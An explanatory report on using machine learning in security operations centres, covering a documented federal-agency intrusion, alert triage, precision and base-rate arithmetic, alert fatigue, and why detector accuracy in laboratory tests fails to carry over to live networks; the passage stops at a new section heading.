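# Machine learning in security decisions: choosing where it helps and judging whether it can be attacked

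## Where machine learning sits in security work

An organisation's computers record logins, file downloads, network connections and programs starting up, and a very small part of that record comes from people who mean harm. Security teams use machine learning to find that part. A programmer fits a model to examples instead of writing out every condition that makes something hostile, and the model then scores new files, messages, logins or alerts. Mail filters have worked like this for years. More recently, teams have begun to use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, for part of the investigation.

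It is hard to tell in advance whether a particular use of machine learning will help. A model can score well on test data and still produce more false alarms than analysts can handle, or miss an intruder. Unlike most uses of machine learning, security also involves an adversary. Someone who writes a malicious file can keep changing it until the model lets it through. An organisation therefore has to ask whether a system would withstand an attack, as well as whether it helps in normal use. Intruders can also use machine learning, so the organisation has to ask what would protect it from intruders who do.

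### One intrusion, from first record to response

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. John Hubbard, writing for the training company SANS, lists the stages of its work as collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating and responding. A break-in at a US federal agency in July 2024 went through all of these stages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reconstructed it in advisory AA25-266A. The intruders got in on 11 July through GeoServer, a program for publishing map data, using a flaw that had been public for eleven days.

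Two systems do most of the recording. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that runs on each laptop or server, logs what programs do and raises alerts. A security information and event management platform (SIEM) gathers logs from firewalls, servers and applications into a central database so that analysts can search them together. Staff decide which machines to cover, and no later stage can make up for a gap. In *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that control who may log in, and so cannot see events on the other two. The federal agency had no endpoint protection on its web server. On 14 July the intruders used that server to run Stowaway, a freely available tool that relays traffic to an outside server.

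A detector is software that reads these records and raises alerts to flag activity that may be hostile. It decides what to flag using rules that people wrote or a trained model. A detector that is too insensitive misses attacks, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that teams may come to rely on the absence of alerts. The directorate considers oversensitivity the more common problem, in which analysts tire of false alarms and miss real ones. At the federal agency, the EDR tool detected Stowaway on the GeoServer machine and raised an alert on 15 July, four days after the break-in.

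Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it or pass it on for investigation, and junior ("tier-1") analysts usually make it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine in a university SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts during a 14-month study. The analyst checks an outside address against reputation services, searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it, looks up which device held that internal address at the time, and finds the device's owner in a register. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs.

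At triage, passing on a harmless alert takes up other analysts' time. Closing an alert about a real attack may let the attack go unnoticed, because a closed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. An alert that nobody opens has the same effect. At the federal agency, an unopened alert gave the intruders sixteen more days, by the end of which they had broken into a second GeoServer and were uploading files to a database server.

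Security teams commonly leave alerts uninvestigated. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day, based on a survey of 250 professionals commissioned by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. Respondents to the same survey put the average investigation at about 75 minutes, according to IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026). At that rate, fully investigating every alert would take 125 hours of work a day, or about sixteen analysts on eight-hour shifts. Respondents left 28% of alerts uninvestigated. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports a figure of 55% from a survey by Dropzone AI, another vendor. Both surveys found a backlog, but its size is uncertain.

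On 31 July the EDR tool flagged the file 1.txt on the agency's database server. More alerts followed, and this time the SOC investigated. In an investigation, analysts start from the alert and gather other available records to work out what happened and how far the intrusion spread. A wrong conclusion can leave the intruder with a foothold the defenders do not know about. The agency's analysts traced the activity back to the first GeoServer and called in CISA, whose analysis started slowly because the agency could not give it remote access to the SIEM.

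The SOC also isolated the database server, which was part of the response stage. In this stage, responders cut machines off from the network, block traffic and cancel passwords. People usually decide on these steps, though security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms can carry out scripted ones automatically. If such a platform responds to ordinary behaviour as an attack, it disrupts the organisation's own services.

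### Rules, signatures and three kinds of model

Hand-written detection predates the machine learning models, and security teams still rely on it for much of their detection. A signature is a pattern that identifies a known threat, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A rule states a condition on behaviour. One example in *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) is to escalate if an account logs in from two places more than 500 miles apart in less time than the journey would take. Anyone on the team can read such a rule, see why it fired and change the distance limit.

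But harmless activity often meets the condition too. One signature at the university SOC fires whenever a Windows machine contacts a public service that reports the caller's internet address, because password-stealing malware uses such services, but the services themselves are benign. Endpoint products work largely by matching events against rules of this type, and *Carbon Filter* (Bates, 2024) estimates that analysts spend more than half their time on false alerts. Rules also cover only the behavior their writers anticipated.

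Classifiers replace the hand-written condition with examples labelled as attacks or non-attacks. The examples can be files, emails or alerts. The Automated Alert Classification and Triage system, which *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) lists as related work, learns from analysts' triage decisions. It dismisses clearly benign alerts and moves critical ones up the queue. If analysts habitually closed a type of attack by mistake, the model would learn to close it too.

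An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so it needs no examples of attacks. Tsegai and colleagues describe a version that treats a system's log as a sequence of events. If a server's log shows a login, a backup and a logout every night, a new administrator account created between the backup and the logout would stand out, even if no one had seen that attack before. A technician setting up an account for a new colleague would also stand out, because the detector measures only how unusual an event is, not whether it is hostile.

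An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps with tools, such as searching logs. It can choose its next search based on what the last one returned, whereas classifiers and anomaly detectors process evidence by a fixed procedure. The university SOC's agent reads a ticket, runs the same lookups as a tier-1 analyst and drafts a report. Its tools can only read data, and the analyst makes the decision.

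The agent misread one alert about the address-lookup service, which included a link to a sample of password-stealing malware as documentation. It reported the sample as though it had been found on the machine. In fifteen other cases, it could not reach a verdict on connections to a Cloudflare tunnel, a way of exposing a private computer to the internet. Analysts closed these cases as benign because they knew that students on that network often set up tunnels. Banstola and colleagues observe that none of the agent's tools could supply that fact.

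An attacker can target any of these models. Evasion means changing a malicious item so that a trained model classifies it as harmless. Poisoning means corrupting the data or labels a model learns from. How much each matters depends on the threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and of what the attacker can change.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

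A yes-or-no verdict on an item has four possible outcomes, whatever makes the decision. An attack is a true positive if the system flags it and a false negative if the system lets it through. A harmless item is a false positive if the system flags it and a true negative if the system lets it through.

Tsegai and colleagues provide a set of counts to work with. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, and gave language-model agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts to triage with the correct answers hidden. In their own design, AIDA, one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a separate judge demands stronger evidence before closing an alert than before escalating it. The rates they published for AIDA imply these counts:

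| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 218 (true positives) | 7 (false negatives) | 225 |
| Harmless alerts | 12 (false positives) | 1,010 (true negatives) | 1,022 |
| Total | 230 | 1,017 | 1,247 |

Recall is the share of malicious alerts that the system flags, here 218 of 225, or 96.9%. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are malicious, here 218 of 230, or 94.8%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that the system flags, here 12 of 1,022, or 1.2%. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. Both reflect the same 12 mistakes, but they are calculated from different totals. In this sample, 18% of alerts were malicious. Where attacks are rarer, precision is lower even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

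Five more common agent designs, running on the same underlying model, each missed at least 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). The large gap between them and AIDA probably reflects a real difference in how the agents gathered and reviewed evidence. But two web-server rules produced 220 of the attack alerts, and neither fired on anything harmless. In hindsight, a one-line instruction to escalate alerts from those two rules and close all others would have beaten AIDA on both recall and precision. The results also come from one recorded scenario, so they are a poor basis for predicting how AIDA would perform in another network.

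Few security teams track how often their AI tools make mistakes. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 45% of practitioners track the time and money AI saves them, but 25% track recall and 17% track the false positive rate.

### How widely security teams use it

By the broadest measure, about four in five survey respondents use AI or machine learning in security work. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) put the use of AI or machine learning tools at 79% among 444 practitioners, and Bromiley put the use of AI in security strategy at 78%, up from 50% a year earlier. Both surveys come from SANS, which accepts sponsorship for its research, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security.

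Companies with products to sell ran most of the other surveys. They include Prophet Security, Dropzone AI and the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint, whose results Infosecurity Magazine covered in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*. Strike48, which sells security agents, published one survey in May, in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), and another for the second half of the year, which Infosecurity Magazine also covered.

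| Who ran the survey | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SANS, from Crowley | Any AI or machine learning tool | 79% |
| SANS, from Crowley | AI or machine learning as a defined part of SOC work | 36% |
| Prophet Security, from Kohgadai | AI running in the SOC | 40% |
| Dropzone AI, from ITPro | AI in full production | 39% |
| Flashpoint, from Infosecurity Magazine | Agents in active use for defence | 25% |
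| Strike48, May | Agents in production for a single use case | 36% |
| Strike48, second half of 2026, from Infosecurity Magazine | Agents deployed in the SOC | 74% |

Question wording explains much of the spread. Crowley's 79% includes 36% who use the tools as part of a defined workflow and 43% who use them outside one. When Bromiley asked users how far their deployment had progressed, 21% were piloting, 33% had early production systems they did not consider essential, and the remaining 45% or so described more settled deployments. That last group is about 35% of all respondents, close to Crowley's 36%.

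Strike48's two figures do not measure growth, although Strike48 presents them as a rise from 36% to 74% in about half a year. The May survey had 100 respondents and the later one had 534. The surveys also asked different questions, one about being "in production for a single use case" and the other about being "deployed".

Figures from the research firm Gartner differ even more. MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* quotes a Gartner survey in which 42% of security leaders said their organisations were piloting or already using agents for threat detection and response. Gartner's market assessment of the same year put adoption of AI SOC agents at 1 to 5%. The 2026 edition kept that range, according to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations*, and gave 20 to 50% for AI assistants built into existing security products. Gartner also warned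 in that edition that vendors market many such assistants as agents, and managers who answer surveys may well count them as agents too.

Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud and Oliver Rochford of Aunoo AI drew on more than 30 vendor briefings and on interviews with practitioners. Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached* summarises their finding that teams switch features on for evaluation, then ignore them or work around them during incidents. Vendors often count those teams as adopters in their statistics, so the figure of about a third for machine learning as a settled part of the work is more trustworthy than the headline numbers. Survey estimates for agents vary widely, and the highest comes from a company that sells agents.

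Most teams that use agents limit what the agents can do on their own. In the later Strike48 survey, 30% said they let agents act with high or full autonomy, 23% let them act within set boundaries, and 47% had people carry out the actions or approve them first.

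## Rare attacks, unequal costs and the arithmetic of alarms

AIDA's precision of about 95% came from a sample in which 18% of alerts were malicious. Most detectors work on raw events, where attacks are thousands of times rarer. At that rate, even a detector with better error rates than AIDA's can produce fifty false alarms for every real attack it detects.

### Precision when attacks are rare

If a network records one million events a day and 20 are malicious, the base rate, meaning the share of examined items that are malicious, is one in 50,000, or 0.002%. A detector with 99% recall flags an average of 19.8 of those 20 events a day. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless ones. That makes about 1,020 alerts a day, and an analyst who opens one has about a 2% chance of finding an attack.

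Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives precision for any set of rates:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all events that are malicious and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged. In the example, precision is 0.0000198 ÷ 0.00101978, or 1.94%. Perfect recall would raise it only to 1.96%, because false alarms make up nearly all of the denominator. To reach 50% precision, the detector would have to flag no more harmless events than malicious ones, about 20 a day. That requires a false positive rate near 0.002%, one-fiftieth of its current rate.

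*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to security. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions that leave ten records each, which gives the base rate used above. He concluded that such a site needs a false positive rate of around one in 100,000, at which a third of its alarms would still be false even with perfect recall.

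A longer version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared that requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors raised false alarms at least ten times too often. The best signature-based system in a US military evaluation came close to meeting the requirement, though Axelsson doubted that the result would hold on other networks.

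Axelsson also grouped the records into blocks of ten and counted each block as one event. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision is still 2%, but the site gets 100 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. A false positive rate is therefore of little use for estimating workload until the vendor explains what counts as one item.

The same detector has much higher precision on a stream that contains many attacks. If staff report suspicious emails and 12% of the reported messages are malicious, then 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate give a precision of 99%. Actual precision would probably be lower, because the 0.1% rate describes a stream in which almost everything is plainly harmless. Staff report messages that look like attacks, so the harmless ones among them are harder to classify, and the detector will make more mistakes on them. If recall fell to 90% and the false positive rate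 rose to 5%, precision would be 71%, still far above 2%. To find the actual precision, the team would have to measure the error rates again on reported mail.

### Weighing a false alarm against a missed attack

A precision of 2% sounds useless, but whether it is depends on costs. Let p be the probability that an event is malicious. Ignoring the event costs p × C_miss on average, where C_miss is the loss from a missed attack. Raising an alert costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, where C_false is the cost of checking a harmless event. Alerting is the cheaper choice when:

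p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a needless check costs $20 and a missed malicious event costs $50,000, the threshold for checking an alert is a 0.04% chance that it is real, or one in 2,500. About 2% of the alerts in the queue are real, which is well above that threshold. Checking 1,000 false alarms costs $20,000 a day, and the 19.8 real alerts could prevent $990,000 in losses. Analysts will fail to recognise some of those attacks, but checking the queue would save money even if they caught only a few. The $50,000 is a guess, but if analysts recognised every attack, the checks would break even at about $1,000 per malicious event.

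The rule applies to each event, whereas 2% is an average over the queue. Some of the lowest-scoring alerts may have less than a 0.04% chance of being real, and the team would save money by dropping them. To find them, it needs the probability that each alert is real, but many models produce scores that only rank events.

Some organisations will find it easier to say how much damage they could tolerate than to estimate the cost of a missed attack. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) gives an algorithm for that case, which picks a threshold for each period to minimise the cost of false alarms while keeping the damage from any attack within a set limit.

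Biggio (2024), in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, writes that when attacks are very rare, even extremely low false positive rates are typically unacceptable in many security applications. The cost rule suggests a narrower claim, that such rates are unacceptable where a false alarm is expensive or nobody has time to check it. Lack of time is the more common problem in a SOC.

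### When analysts run out of time

At ten minutes each, the 1,020 daily alerts in the example take 170 hours, or about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Few teams are that large. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) studied the nine-member SOC of a US supercomputing centre, where the network monitoring tool alone raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day.

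Three analysts can check 144 alerts a day. If they open alerts in order of arrival, they get through 14% of the queue and find about three of the 20 malicious events. Suppose they raise the detector's threshold, which lowers recall to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.01%.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Alerts a day | 1,020 | 114 |
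| Precision | 2% | 12% |
| Hours to check them all | 170 | 19 |
| Malicious events found by 3 analysts | 2.8 | 14 |
| Malicious events found by 22 analysts | 19.8 | 14 |

The small team finds five times as many attacks with the lower-recall detector. The original threshold is better for a team of 22, because the extra 5.8 malicious events are worth $290,000 and the extra false alarms cost $18,000. A vendor that does not know how many alerts a customer can check therefore cannot set the best threshold for that customer. On these figures, hiring analysts would also be worth the money, but a team has to set its current threshold for the analysts it already has.

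*Constraint Migration* (2026) proves a general version of this. Once there are more alerts than analysts can investigate, further alerts yield no more findings if precision stays the same, and fewer findings if it falls. Lowering a threshold usually reduces precision because it lets in events that look less like attacks.

A team that investigates alerts in order of score, highest first, doesn't need to set a threshold, but it must be able to compare the alerts before investigating them. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) describes a replay of recorded activity in which a limit of ten alerts discarded both alerts that pointed to an attack, because earlier alerts had filled the ten places. Four of the five models in the detector had agreed on both alerts, and raising the limit restored them. In another test in the paper, a limit of ten kept both attack campaigns and a limit of five lost both.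 These single cases don't give a failure rate, but they show that a limit on alerts can discard attacks the detector has found.

Alerts also take different amounts of time to investigate. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) assigns each type of alert the effort needed to investigate it and limits the total to what the defenders have available. A team working this way would sometimes put a two-minute check ahead of a two-hour investigation that was more likely to uncover an attack.

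### Acting without an analyst

A false alarm costs much more when software acts on it. Suppose a system disconnects a machine from the network every time the detector in the example raises an alert, and each wrong disconnection costs $5,000 in lost work. The 1,000 false alarms would cost $5 million a day, five times what the disconnections could save.

The required probability is higher still if an analyst is available to check before anyone acts. If a real intruder would do $1,000 of further damage during the check, acting at once costs (1 − p) × $5,000 on average, where p is the probability that the intrusion is real, and waiting costs p × $1,000 plus $20 for the check. Acting at once is cheaper only when p is above 83%, compared with 0.04% for raising an alert. At night, with nobody on shift and the full $50,000 at stake, the threshold falls to 9%. Faster intruders also lower it, which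 is the main argument for automatic containment.

An action needs less certainty if it is reversible and a mistake would do little harm, as when a router temporarily blocks an outside address. The supercomputing centre's router does this automatically, and Yang and colleagues attributed 3.9 million alerts over 20 months to attempts from addresses it had blocked. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the router.

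Mistrust of automatic responses can also do harm. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A newly installed detector detected the malware, and one of Target's SOCs passed the alarm to another, which took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. The researchers say this is not unusual, because frequent false alarms make most SOCs wary of any automatic decision that could disrupt the business.

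### What false alarms do to analysts

Security staff call the strain of too many alarms alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, defines it by the share of alerts that go uninvestigated, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly treat as malicious, and the decline in the quality of their decisions. Evidence on uninvestigated alerts is plentiful but comes largely from vendors. In the Prophet Security survey that IT-Online reported, 60% of respondents said that an uninvestigated alert later became a serious incident, and 40% said they had disabled detection rules, or considered doing so, because they could not keep up with the alerts.

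There is less evidence that false alarms impair judgement. Axelsson thought most operators would lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false. He based this on research in power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had run the experiment with intrusion alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) later did so with 51 people recruited at a US university. Each judged 50 alerts about accounts that had logged in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. The share of false alerts was 50% for one group and 86% for the other.

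The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and its median precision was 33%, against 80% for the other group. Bayes' rule accounts for most of the difference in precision, which the paper treats as a loss of accuracy that better detectors would prevent. Only seven of the 50 alerts given to the group with more false alarms were real. If its members had made mistakes at the same rates as the other group, their precision would still have been between 30% and 40%. Both groups judged about three quarters of the alerts correctly.

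The slowdown is harder to dismiss, and it matters for a team that is already short of time. Recall did not differ significantly between the groups, but with seven real alerts per person, the experiment could have missed a moderate decline. It also lasted only an hour, so it provides little evidence about how months of false alarms affect people.

Interviews give a better idea of what working analysts mean by a false alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. The 99% in their title is one analyst's estimate. Most of the alarms behind that figure were what another analyst called benign triggers, where the rule works as intended but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", which is also the database command for deleting a table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the SOC could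 not switch the rule off without missing real ones.

Yang and colleagues later counted such cases among 14.4 million alerts. They could link 1,114, about 0.01%, to successful attacks. At least 49% were benign triggers, 27% came from attacks that failed, and the researchers could not explain the rest. This mix makes it hard to train a filter on old alerts, because a failed attack and a successful one can look the same on the network, as can an intruder's scan and the security team's own.

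*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats a criticism that filtering alerts with machine learning is an "end of pipe" solution to a problem that begins with unspecific detection rules. Teams adjust their rules, often by adding exceptions for activity they believe is harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in rule collections.

To write a good exception, the team has to understand why the alert was harmless. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases from their own network. The analysts made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations matched the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. An analyst could easily close an alert correctly and then write an exception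 that hides something else. These percentages come from one SOC and six cases, and may differ a good deal elsewhere.

### Combining weak signals

The arithmetic so far treats each alert separately, but defenders can combine alerts from several detectors. Suppose a second detector flags 90% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones. On its own, it would raise 10,000 false alarms a day, far too many to be useful. But if the two detectors make their mistakes independently and the team looks only at events that both flag, 17.8 real alerts and 10 false ones remain each day, raising precision from 2% to 64%.

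Independence is a strong assumption, because a harmless event such as a vulnerability scan or a software update can set off several detectors at once. If half of the events that caused false alarms in the first detector also triggered the second, 500 false alarms would remain and precision would be about 3%.

Many SOCs already use a version of this called risk-based alerting, which adds up evidence about a machine or user before asking anyone to look. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic evaluation of the method. Uetz and colleagues scored each alert by the severity of its rule, the number of alerts and of different rules triggered around the same time, and how rare and irregular that type of alert was. Given one real and one false alert chosen at random, the combined score ranked the real one higher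 92% of the time, averaged over eight datasets, compared with 72% for severity alone.

In the dataset with the smallest share of real alerts, 44 out of 9,186, the top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the alerts had been ranked by severity. But some 95% of the alerts in that top tenth were false, and at ten minutes each they would have kept five analysts busy for the four days the data covered. The method needs no training data and can score about 400 alerts a second on a desktop computer. Uetz and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone proposing a language model for this job should first show that it does better.

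The best scores also depend on alerts from both before and after the one being ranked, which delays the ranking by half an hour if the window is an hour long. With earlier alerts only, the average fell from 92% to 75%. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, although the method did very well on the one from a real company.

Uetz and colleagues also left the hardest case out of their evaluation. They excluded one collection of about 130,000 alerts because only two came from the attack, too few for stable results. That rate, one in 65,000, is close to the base rate in the million-event example. Their success with more common attacks is good evidence that combining signals reduces the workload, but it does not show that the method works when attacks are that rare.

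Ranking alerts also cannot help with an attack that raises no alert. Yang and colleagues matched 11 successful attacks on the supercomputing centre against its alerts and found that the network monitoring tool had detected seven. Account owners and other sources reported the other four, which included data theft and phishing emails sent from a compromised account.

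## Why laboratory accuracy does not carry over to a live network

The calculations so far assumed that a detector's recall and false positive rate are known. In practice those numbers come from a test on stored data, and a detector that does well on that data often does much worse on a live network. Biggio writes that despite the impressive performance in many published papers, "the reality is quite different". Most of the reasons have little to do with the choice of model.

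### Sommer and Paxson's argument

In their 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had succeeded in so many other fields while hardly any organisation relied on anomaly detectors to find network intruders. They concluded that machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. A spam filter trains on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, then decides which of the two a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector has only ordinary traffic to learn from. That works if the training data contain every kind of ordinary traffic (the "closed world" of the title), but no real network supplies such data.

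Mistakes also do more harm in security than in, for example, book recommendation. Sommer and Paxson gave the name "semantic gap" to the difference between finding that something is unusual and knowing that it is hostile.

Even in ordinary traffic, the mix of applications, the length of connections and the volume of data can change within hours on a single network, and they differ between organisations. This makes it hard to define normal traffic for one network, and harder still to apply that definition to another. Researchers also lacked good data for measuring progress. Organisations rarely share their traffic because it contains private information, so many researchers were still testing on simulated traffic that a US military project had recorded in 1998 and 1999.

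Sommer and Paxson recommended choosing a narrow task, stating the threat model, and working out why a detector succeeds or fails instead of only reporting its score.

Much of this still applies. Errors do as much harm as ever, because the base-rate arithmetic is the same for any model. Language-model agents have narrowed the semantic gap because they can look up context, but they can still lack local knowledge, as the university SOC's agent did. Novelty remains a problem for trained classifiers. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, writes that these classifiers detect new variants more easily in malware families (groups of related malicious programs) with many known samples than in small or emerging families. Later researchers have measured the effects of variation between networks and of test data quality.

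### Ten ways to overrate a detector

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists ten common pitfalls in security research, grouped by the stage at which they occur.

| Stage | Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the detector will meet in use |
| Data collection | Inaccurate labels | Some labels are wrong or change later |
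| Model design | Data snooping | Training uses information that nobody would have in practice |
| Model design | Spurious correlations | The model learns an accident of the dataset, such as the address range most attacks came from |
| Model design | Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings or thresholds on the test data |
| Evaluation | Inappropriate baseline | Researchers do not compare the model with simpler methods |
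| Evaluation | Inappropriate measures | The reported score hides the errors that matter |
| Evaluation | Base-rate fallacy | Researchers ignore the rarity of attacks when interpreting the score |
| Deployment | Laboratory-only evaluation | Researchers never test under realistic conditions |
| Deployment | Inappropriate threat model | Researchers do not consider attacks on the model itself |

They then looked for these pitfalls in 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers assessed each paper, resolving unclear cases in its favor, and a third helped settle disagreements. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Laboratory-only evaluation, inappropriate measures and inappropriate threat models each affected more than half. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22%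 of the instances found.

The 30 papers were prominent work at selective conferences rather than a random sample, so there is little reason to expect better work elsewhere. Forty-nine of the researchers behind them answered a survey, and all accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the pitfalls.

Arp and colleagues reran several published systems to see how much such mistakes matter. One was Kitsune, a neural-network intrusion detector. Its test data covered 119 minutes of traffic on a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine other connected devices. The Mirai malware began to infect the network after 74 minutes. Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet and feeds them to twelve autoencoders, small neural networks that learn to reproduce normal traffic and reproduce other traffic poorly. Another autoencoder turns their output into one anomaly score.

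Against this the researchers set a rule that only counts packets. It takes the number of packets in a sliding ten-second window and compares it with the lower and upper quartiles, Q1 and Q3, of the counts in clean traffic. The rule treats a packet as harmless if its window's count lies between these limits:

Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) and Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune detected 88.2% of the malicious packets, while the counting rule detected 99.6%. The attack changed the volume of traffic so much that counting packets was enough to detect it. All harmless activity also seemed to stop when the attack began, which suggests a fault in the recording. Packet counts would not be a reliable way to catch a careful intruder, and Kitsune may well be better at detecting other attacks, but this test provides no evidence of that because a trivial rule did better.

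In *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) found that benchmarks for malware detection have a similar weakness and often make complex models look more valuable than they are. One of the simple methods they used for comparison, 1R, classifies each file by a single feature.

### Training on the future

Researchers often test a detector by cross-validation. They shuffle the samples, divide them into parts (often ten), train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. Because of the shuffling, the training set contains samples related to almost every test sample, including some from malware families that did not yet exist when the test sample appeared. A detector in use could not have been trained on those later families.

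*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% were malicious, close to the paper's estimate for Android apps in general. The study tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, first with shuffled data and then by training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the following two years. It repeated the tests with 90% malware, similar to the mix behind MaMaDroid's best published result. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

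| Order of samples | Share of malware | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| In time order | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| In time order | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The third row is less reassuring than it looks, because a useless detector could also score well. If 90% of the apps are malicious, a rule that flags every app has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95. An unrealistically high share of malware can therefore hide how much a detector's performance declines over time.

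Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test. All training samples must be older than all test samples. Harmless and malicious samples must come from the same period, or the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use. Applying these conditions can change which detector scores best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score, up to 0.99, but it came last in the fair test, behind DREBIN and a deep-learning detector that scored 0.64.

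Drift, the change in harmless or hostile activity that makes a trained model less accurate, is still easy to find, though its speed varies widely. In *Moirae* (2026), detectors trained on Android apps from 2011 to 2016 were tested on apps from each of the next five years. One detector's accuracy fell from 92% in 2017 to 62% in 2021. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports a milder decline for a malware classifier built on EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows programs. The classifier's F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.905 between the earliest and latest quarters of a test set covering mid-2023 through 2024.

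The system proposed in *Moirae*, a group of AI agents that examine a running app without any training on labelled samples, kept its accuracy between about 87% and 92% throughout. This may not be an exception to Sommer and Paxson's rule about novelty, because the language model was released years after those apps and its training data may have included descriptions of their malware. The test therefore does not show how well the system would detect malware newer than the model. Recall had also fallen to about 77% by 2021, because some apps did not show their malicious behaviour while the system was monitoring them.

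More recent work has found that keeping samples in time order can be difficult and is not enough. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested five detectors on two Android datasets that cover the same years and meet all three conditions. The detectors still scored consistently higher on one dataset than on the other. Scores also depended on the years used for training and testing. On the harder dataset, a detector called MalScan had an average F1 of 0.42 when trained on 2015 and tested on 2016, but 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. The researchers call this temporal luck and recommend averaging over several splits.

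Researchers need to know how old samples are to put them in order. Windows programs carry a creation time, but nothing ensures that it is accurate. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) examined about 2.9 million Windows programs and found clearly implausible times, such as dates after the file had already been seen, in 24% of the harmless files and 45% of the malicious ones used for training. They tried several kinds of model to recover the right order, and the best ordered 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers therefore depend on the date a file first reached a service such as VirusTotal, which scans submitted files with many antivirus engines. Not all researchers have access to those dates, and a file may have been in circulation long before anyone submitted it.

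### Data from another source

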